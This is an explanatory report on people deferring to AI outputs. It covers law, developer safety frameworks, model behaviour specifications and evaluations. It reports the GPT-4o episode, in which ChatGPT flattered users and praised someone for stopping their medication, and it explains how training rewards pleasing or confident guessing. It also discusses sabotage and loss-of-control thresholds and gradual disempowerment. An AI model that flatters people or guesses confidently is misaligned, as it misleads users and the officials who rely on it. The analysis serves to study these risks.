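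The department reasonably argues that soldiers need to know in advance whether a tool will work and that nobody elected Anthropic, but it could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. Seventeen former senior national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation, MeriTalk reported. That worry applies to a clause on human review as much as to one on surveillance.

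OpenAI reached an agreement with the department in the same week. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "high-stakes automated decisions" among the uses OpenAI won't allow, giving it three red lines to Anthropic's two. The contract clause it quotes is narrower. It permits all lawful purposes and bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that already require human approval under law, regulation or department policy. The clause adds no approval requirement of its own, so in effect OpenAI left it to the government to decide when human approval is necessary.

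OpenAI replies that it doesn't rely on that clause alone. It also runs the models on its own cloud system, keeps control of the safety software and involves security-cleared staff. It claims that these measures let it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. The software might well detect a request to select targets. It would have more trouble detecting that an officer had approved the resulting list without reading the intelligence behind it. This is the same problem as in the insurer example. Security-cleared staff may notice more, but outsiders can't check what they find. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof that the limits hold.

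### What the law requires anyway

A customer can negotiate an exemption from a developer's usage policy but not from the law, and a court or regulator can demand records that the developer never sees. Three laws take different approaches to human review.

The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

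Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A token signature would therefore probably not exempt an organisation from Article 22. But it would be hard to prove that the signature was a token one, because an organisation whose official signed a refusal without reading it will describe her as the decision-maker.

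The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of systems it classifies as high-risk to arrange for human oversight before anything goes wrong. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and asylum. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. They must be able to understand its limits and override its output, and the article specifically mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

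An agency would not satisfy Article 26 by assigning oversight to an untrained clerk who may not overrule the system. It is less clear whether the agency would comply by assigning a trained official who has that authority but signs three hundred recommendations a day without reading them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 generally requires a person to check each output against the evidence, although Article 14 does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. The agency could argue that it had appointed a competent overseer, but a regulator could answer that someone with ninety seconds per case doesn't have the necessary support.

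These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

California's law covers a narrower subject and requires a more demanding review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

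If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A token signature therefore doesn't satisfy the law. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explicitly requires this kind of verification.

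The reviewer may still check the wrong records. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, though her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who checks only the timecards will find the same absences and may conclude that the system was right.

An earlier version of the bill would have made this mistake less likely because it required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final version lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output (CDF Labor Law, 2026). TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* therefore slightly overstates the duty when it reports that humans must provide their own evidence.

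The employer also has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can request a description of the data about her that the system used. This gives her a realistic chance of pointing out that the system missed her leave. The written notice also makes a sham review riskier, because the employer has to state that somebody checked the output.

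Because of the word "primarily", a manager who claims that the system's score was only one of several considerations may not have to corroborate it or give the employee a notice. The act also doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors, all of which were in a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. A union can use a collective agreement to waive the act's protections, and some defence and aerospace work under federal rules or contracts is exempt.

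California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act. Employers face a civil penalty of $500 per violation, plus any other relief a court may order. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages, so a dismissed employee who suspects that no one reviewed her file will mostly have to persuade an official to investigate.

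## Do the frontier safety frameworks cover this risk?

The developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are procedures for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Unlike usage policies, which set rules for customers, these frameworks set rules for the developer. Each framework lists dangers, defines a threshold for each one (usually a new capability) and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses it. If a framework listed deference to models as a danger, the developer would have to look for it and couldn't leave the matter to its customers.

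None of the frameworks below treats overreliance as a risk in its own right. One of Anthropic's thresholds mentions reliance, but only where the model itself might commit sabotage.

### What each framework lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the two companies' main safety policies. Each company also has a separate document for regulators. Anthropic said it published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 because a Californian law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and covers Californian and EU rules.

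The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several companies' frameworks in 2025. This section takes Google DeepMind's categories from the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and the dates of the Google and Meta framework versions from its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Either company may have changed its list since.

| Framework | Risks it covers | Nearest to deference |
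|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Misaligned AI that people rely on heavily |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
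| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation |
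| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats | None |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main framework because most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the highest threshold for hacking ability. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page for 7 October to 9 November include no new version. Astra's hacking ability and a break-in by an unreleased model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted the rewrite, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover deference to AI.

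Anthropic's framework comes closest to covering this risk. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Most thresholds ignore how much people rely on a model, but this one includes it, and Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". However, the threshold describes sabotage by the model that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where models could influence the training and testing of their successors, and perhaps later in government. The threshold wouldn't cover a benefits agency that accepts Claude's honest mistakes on every claim.

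Anthropic does worry about unchecked output in its own field. It recommends that once models do much of the research behind a developer's risk assessments, the developer demand very strong evidence, because the models may have manipulated it. An unchecked mistake could also mislead the developer, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

### Manipulation and loss of control

Harmful manipulation might seem to cover deference. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the big developers' regulatory documents follow, defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A benefits official could be such a decision-maker, so the category would apply if a model misled her to get a claim refused.

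It doesn't apply if she signs after a sincere but wrong answer, because the model had no strategy. Liu and colleagues' experiment includes a case that is harder to classify, in which the assistant talked a participant out of his doubts. That was persuasion, and a test for manipulation might detect it, but most of the participants who accepted errors never objected.

The EU's Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The benefits agency can still switch its model off, but if it has dismissed the staff who knew the rules, doing so would halt its work, which makes switching off much less likely. The definition doesn't clearly cover an agency that has control but can't practically use it.

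OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests how it might treat deference. It dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The Model Spec has since October 2026 named human agency as one of five core values, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. A year after dropping persuasion, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI (2026) described that document as focused on specific legal obligations, so the EU Code is probably why the category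 returned.

### Would widespread deference pass OpenAI's test?

OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a risk to its main framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. This test can be applied to two versions of the concern. In one, a developer updates a model and the new version starts giving wrong drug doses to every hospital that uses it. In the other, officials, judges and managers hand over more and more decisions to the model until few of them could decide without it.

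For a risk to count as **plausible**, OpenAI asks for an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm. The path is short in the bad update scenario, where the model gives a wrong dose, a doctor accepts it and a patient takes the drug. The slow version also has a path, though it takes many steps over years and people could reverse course at any of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, described this path at the Federal Reserve in 2025.

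**Measurable.** OpenAI wants capability tests that closely track the danger. Deference fits this criterion least well, because the danger depends on what people do with a model's answer. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models did far better alone than when members of the public used them, so a test of the model alone would have missed most of what went wrong. If OpenAI was right in 2023 that people check less as errors become rarer, people could even defer more to a model that scores better.

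OpenAI defines **severe** harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The known cases are far smaller. The cancelled humanities grants, for instance, were worth a little over $100 million.

The bad update could in theory do much more harm. Suppose doctors ask the model about ten million doses a week and the update makes one answer in a thousand wrong. That gives 10,000 wrong answers a week. If doctors accept half of them and one in a hundred of those kills a patient, 50 people die each week. At that rate, the update would have to go unnoticed for 40 weeks to kill 2,000 people. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that severity depends heavily on how often people accept errors and how quickly somebody notices.

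The definition of severity also matters. OpenAI's document for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The invented update would pass 50 deaths early in its second week. It is unclear whether thousands of separate prescriptions count as a single incident, and the slow version almost certainly doesn't.

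The harm must be **new**, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, without frontier AI. Institutions deferred to computers long before language models existed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases involving data from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. But a single model can advise hospitals, courts and benefits offices at once, on questions that no earlier software could answer, and that may be new.

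**Immediate or irreversible.** A wrong dose can do immediate harm. An agency can repay a wrongly refused benefit, but it can't undo the eviction that followed. The harm from gradually relying more on AI is not immediate, but it could become irreversible once nobody remembers how to do the work.

Deference therefore fails OpenAI's test, for partly different reasons in the two versions. Hospitals would probably notice the bad update before it killed thousands of people, and nobody has a measure of the slow loss. The requirement to measure the model's capabilities counts against both versions.

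Anthropic's test is looser, because it defines catastrophic risk through examples, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the slow version could fit that description. Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain in regular Risk Reports how it chose which risks to assess, and treats the listed risks as a minimum, so Anthropic could assess deference without amending the policy. It has chosen to focus the policy on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social impacts.

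### The EU's Code leaves more room

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary text that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same structure in a template for company frameworks, which has four primary risks and space for any others specific to the model.

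The Code lists several factors related to deference among its *sources* of systemic risk: a tendency to hallucinate, a lack of reliability, the level of human oversight and the number of users. A developer considers these sources when it analyses a risk, but a source doesn't require safeguards by itself. For example, poor oversight might make a loss-of-control risk worse, but a developer doesn't have to act merely because its customers have stopped checking the model's answers.

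To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. Deference could easily meet the last two conditions. The first is doubtful, because people also defer to weaker models, such as the one that reportedly summarises UK asylum interviews. A developer could argue that frontier models make the problem worse because they are convincing in more fields, but if that argument succeeded, the developer would have more work to do.

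Signatories to the Code must also set a clear and measurable limit on the acceptable level of every systemic risk they identify, as the Future of Life Institute notes. There is no accepted limit for deference, which gives developers a reason not to identify it as a systemic risk. The risk tiers in OpenAI's document for regulators cover only the four mandatory risks, and Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as covering the same ones.

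### Many institutions, one mistake

The best argument for including deference is that a shared model can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 5 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five follow a single model that wrongly refuses 5 percent of good applicants because it misreads irregular incomes, the chance is one in 20. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but when they share a model, a good applicant refused by one lender can't get a loan from any of the others.

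Human lenders' decisions are already correlated because they share credit records and prejudices, and a shared model adds to that correlation. Buying models from different developers may not remove the added correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, and results on test questions may not carry over to loan applications. Still, a hospital that uses a second model to check the first may be getting less protection than it expects.

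One advantage of a shared error is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once, which is much faster than retraining the staff of five lenders. But somebody has to notice the error first, and each lender sees only its own refusals, which look like ordinary decisions. Only the developer might see the same mistake in the traffic of all five.

This also matters for sector regulation, because a medical regulator watches hospitals and a financial regulator watches banks, but the same faulty model may serve both. OpenAI raised the danger of correlated decisions by banks in its 2023 system card, so the developers already know about it.

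### A gradual loss of influence

The other argument for including this risk in the frameworks holds even if the AI makes no errors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government needs them less and they lose some of their power to resist it.

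In this account, competition drives the process, because a company that insists on slow human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others. A company that no longer needs workers, for instance, is freer to lobby for laws they dislike. This can happen without an AI rebellion, and each step may look sensible at the time. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

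Deference to AI is a small part of this argument. An official who can refuse to sign is a check on her agency, and that check is lost if she signs whatever the model recommends, even though she keeps her job. But most of the argument is about AI replacing people altogether, so an agency full of diligent reviewers wouldn't resolve the concern.

The argument has weaknesses. People who lose economic importance still have votes and property rights, and they can use AI themselves. A claimant with a good assistant may write a far better appeal than he could alone. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal rights count for little if nobody with power depends on the people who hold them. The argument is also hard to test early on, because a country that delegates wisely and one that is losing control would look much the same for years.

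OpenAI's leaders have recently addressed part of this concern. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to a rule for the case Altman described, in which a country's president follows advice he can't understand. But perplexity measures only the model, and the asylum caseworker who doesn't open the transcript could be deferring to a system far short of superintelligence. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

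### Why a developer might leave it out

Much of the harm depends on the deployer. Two hospitals can use the same model, and the one whose pharmacists check every dose may be perfectly safe. That alone doesn't put the risk outside the frameworks, because a chemical attack also depends on what a user does, and every framework in the table covers it. The two risks differ because software can recognise and block a request for help with a nerve agent, but a developer can't tell from a request to check a dose whether a pharmacist will verify the answer.

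There is also no obvious level of capability at which deference becomes dangerous, but this objection is weaker than it looks because developers accept vague thresholds elsewhere. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling, because the earlier wording could be read in two ways. In July it revised the threshold again and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", but kept it, presumably because it considered the danger serious enough.

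A more awkward problem is what the company should do once a model crosses the threshold. The usual safeguards in these frameworks are protection against theft, filters for dangerous requests and delays to release. None of these would get a tired official to open a payslip instead of deferring to the model. Delaying a better model could do harm, because she would keep deferring to the old one, which makes more mistakes. The deployer controls the remedies that might help, such as time for review or access to the evidence, and usage policies and sector laws are the natural place to require them.

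That is a good reason not to make deference a condition for releasing a model, but it does not excuse the developer from measuring the risk, because no hospital or regulator can see how many institutions depend on the same version. Leaving the risk out of the frameworks also makes it easier for legislators to overlook. Company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On balance, a duty to report seems better suited to this risk than a threshold that blocks release.

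### What a reporting duty would have to measure

The number of conversations about medicine or benefits wouldn't tell a regulator much, and neither would an approval rate, which can be high even if nobody reads the recommendations. A useful report would need at least these figures:

| Measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|
| Share of a sector's decisions that depend on one model version | Developer and deployers together |
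| Share of known wrong answers that people accept | Deployers, through trials with realistic cases and workloads |
| Overlap between the errors of different models and versions | Developers and independent testers |
| Time from the first harmful error to its correction | Deployers, regulators and courts |
| How well staff decide when the model is unavailable | Deployers |

A threshold could combine the first two. For example, a developer might have to notify the regulator if one version informs more than a tenth of a country's disability decisions and trials show that officials accept over half of its errors. The numbers would be arbitrary at first, like the 50-death threshold in California's law. Agencies could keep using the model after it crossed the threshold, but the developer could be required to test an update on disability cases before switching every agency to it, and to let agencies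 stay on the old version while they run their own checks.

Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and could include such figures in them. But it lacks much of the data, because it usually can't see which answers led to decisions. If only developers had to report, a regulator would therefore get a count of questions. To learn how many of the answers people acted on, the regulator would have to require records from the agencies as well.

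## How are models trained to respond when a user defers to them?

Developers influence how their models answer users who defer to them, but they can't make those users check the evidence. OpenAI has published a description of the behaviour it trains for in its Model Spec, and Anthropic has done the same in Claude's constitution. Both companies want their models to admit uncertainty and leave personal decisions to the person asking, but they differ on how much advice a model should give.

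OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of rules and sample answers marked as compliant or as violations. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A deployer can override a "developer" rule, a user can override a "user" rule by asking explicitly, and even hints in the conversation can override a "guideline". OpenAI has revised the document several times since the October 2025 version, so some wording may have changed.

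Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s constitution*, mostly explain Anthropic's reasons and expect Claude to weigh them in each case. The two documents compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express it whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when the stakes are high | Be calibrated, and open about confidence and gaps in knowledge |
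| The user's own choices | Help people cope by themselves "rather than overreaching and making decisions for them" | Respect people's right to decide their own affairs and reach their own conclusions |
| Professional advice | Inform people without "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional"; add a short disclaimer | Give frank advice that fits the person's situation |
| Dependence | No relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection; don't try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake |

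A rule's level of authority matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's rule on dependence is a root rule, but its examples are about loneliness, friendship and romance, so it does little for a nurse who asks ChatGPT to confirm every dose. The rule on uncertainty would help her more, but it is only a guideline, which carries less authority.

Anthropic addresses deference more directly. In its view, people can reasonably trust a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, if the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. Claude can help with reliability by giving correct answers. It can do much less to make people's trust depend on its reliability, because a nurse using it sees only its answers and doesn't know how often answers of that kind are wrong.

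### "Just tell me whether to stop taking this drug"

Suppose the man whose blood-pressure tablets make him dizzy loses patience and types this sentence. He now wants the model to make the decision instead of helping him with it.

ChatGPT first has to ask the man which drug he means, and he replies that he takes a beta blocker. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medication and counts guessing that it is ibuprofen as a violation.

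ChatGPT would break OpenAI's rule on professional advice if it answered the man with a bare "yes", and probably also if it answered with a bare "no". It also can't simply send him to a doctor. In another example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and OpenAI counts an answer as a violation if it offers little more than "I'm not a licensed financial advisor". A third example is close to the man's case, because the user gets dizzy when standing up. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. The compliant answer lists likely causes, including medication, suggests standing up slowly and explains when to see a doctor.

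ChatGPT should therefore tell the man that beta blockers can cause dizziness, that stopping them suddenly can be dangerous, and that a pharmacist or doctor can help him change the dose safely. It should also list the symptoms that need urgent care.

The word "just" complicates this because hints can override a guideline, so a user who demands a short answer might unintentionally stop the model from expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's call for extra caution in risky situations suggests that ChatGPT should keep the warning anyway. The man can't override the rule on professional advice, but a pharmacy that builds a chatbot on the model could. OpenAI's usage policy would still require a licensed professional to be appropriately involved.

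Claude has more freedom and could answer, "No, don't stop suddenly, because that can strain your heart. Call your pharmacist or doctor today and ask about a lower dose." OpenAI might count the first sentence as definitive advice. This answer is probably better for an impatient man, who may read only the first line. But it would be a bad answer if his pulse had dropped to 35, so Claude should ask about his other symptoms first.

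He would still be deferring if he accepted the warning about his heart without checking it. But the model would have steered him to someone who can examine him and correct a mistake.

The guidance in both documents applies less well to the benefits official. If she types "Just tell me whether he qualifies", respecting her choice protects her freedom to decide but does nothing for the claimant. OpenAI's rule on professional advice also fits poorly, because people don't normally get a benefits decision from a licensed professional.

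A model's input may not show that someone is making a decision. OpenAI acknowledges that when a business builds its own software on the model, the assistant can't determine how its output relates to what the end user sees or does. For example, a model that summarises asylum interviews might receive only a transcript and an instruction, and neither would show whether the caseworker ever opens the transcript.

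### Why training favours pleasing and confident answers

Models may not always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's announcement post, *Claude’s new constitution*, calls the constitution a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

During training, developers score a model's answers and reinforce those that score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using feedback from both people and AI models. If the scores depend on how pleased people are immediately after reading an answer, the model learns to please them. The man with the tablets may prefer a "yes", and he will rate it before he finds out how stopping the tablets affects him. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting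 their judgement.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising terrible ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. The trial was poorly suited to exposing the problem because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had helped cause it.

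Training can also reward a model for sounding sure. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher on average than one that admits ignorance, even if only one guess in a hundred is right.

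The researchers proposed deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, for instance, the average score for guessing is positive only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

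OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its small models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

The Model Spec conflicts with that kind of ranking. In it, OpenAI prefers a confident right answer, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. A test that gives zero points to the last three doesn't distinguish between them. But the order alone doesn't settle when a model should guess, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and the difference is small for a quiz question but large for a question about a beta blocker.

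Better scoring would help most with questions that have a known answer. Whether the man should stop his tablets depends on his pulse and medical history, which he hasn't given. A model could be perfectly calibrated on quiz questions and still fail to ask him for this information.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but made no change at that time for businesses that build on its models. It added the root rule on dependence to the Model Spec in October 2025. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification could help the benefits official if she asks why a claimant's earnings were over the limit when they weren't.

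Some product changes seem to go the other way. In March 2026, OpenAI updated the everyday ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update directly reflected user feedback. Fewer caveats may well be an improvement if those that remain appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, but OpenAI gave no figures on that in its announcement. Two weeks later, it also cut phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to keep chatting.

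OpenAI also shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. OpenAI didn't report whether this made answers less accurate, but when it launched o3-pro, an earlier model that reasons for longer, it recommended that model for hard questions "where reliability matters more than speed". Users can still choose a longer setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but someone with a medical question may not know this and would then get the shorter default.

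### What the developers measure

OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations that cover 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
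| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o, but some improvement is expected because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote parts of the current document. GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score and was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers. OpenAI reduced that risk by giving the grader a short description of what counts as compliant in each conversation and checking the descriptions against human judgements.

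Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test doesn't weight requirements by importance or by how often they come up, so a requirement about a pirate accent could count as much as one about a drug dose. It averages fewer than three conversations per requirement, so a model could fail every conversation on uncertainty and still score close to 90 percent. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and no users try to trick the model.

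OpenAI has measured sycophancy separately since GPT-4o became notorious for flattery. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it reported that early measurements in ChatGPT showed 69 percent less sycophancy among free users and 75 percent less among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These percentages don't show how often GPT-5 was still sycophantic, or whether it was sycophantic when a user asked about a drug.

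In the constitution, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended, through documents such as its system cards. The card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a chapter on honesty that includes tests with factual questions in several languages and with false premises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, adds a direct test of how well the model follows the constitution. It also includes MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when someone pressures it to.

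These tests cover much of what a model can contribute to overreliance. A model that corrects a false premise is safer for a tired official than one that accepts it. But neither Anthropic card lists a test of whether people would act on an answer without checking it. Guo and Wolfe's test grades only the answers, so ChatGPT could pass by telling the man to call a pharmacist, even if he never called one.

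Developers could run such a test. Both Anthropic cards list a virology "uplift trial", which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic could use a similar design to count how many of a model's wrong answers nurses or claims handlers accept. This would measure deference directly, though it would cost more than an automated test and the result would hold only for that kind of work.

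### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. It said more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. According to OpenAI, the product helps people understand test results, prepare for appointments and follow patterns in their health. OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

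People may use it differently. Someone who has connected ten years of blood tests to ChatGPT has good reason to think it now knows enough to tell her whether to go to hospital. Having those results could improve its answer, but could also make her less likely to question it.

Researchers led by Ashwin Ramaswamy at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this use in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers.

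In 52 percent of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with breathing that was about to fail, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. It was also inconsistent in prompting patients who mentioned suicide to contact a crisis line.

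OpenAI welcomed the research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, because they can ask follow-up questions and add context. It also said it keeps improving the model.

The reply has some merit. A conversation might bring out the symptom that makes an emergency obvious. The 52 percent figure also comes from cases the researchers chose partly because they were difficult, so it doesn't mean that half of all real emergencies get the wrong advice. But real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than clinicians do, and the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did far worse when members of the public used them than when they were tested alone. Models could therefore do better or worse in real use than in the test.

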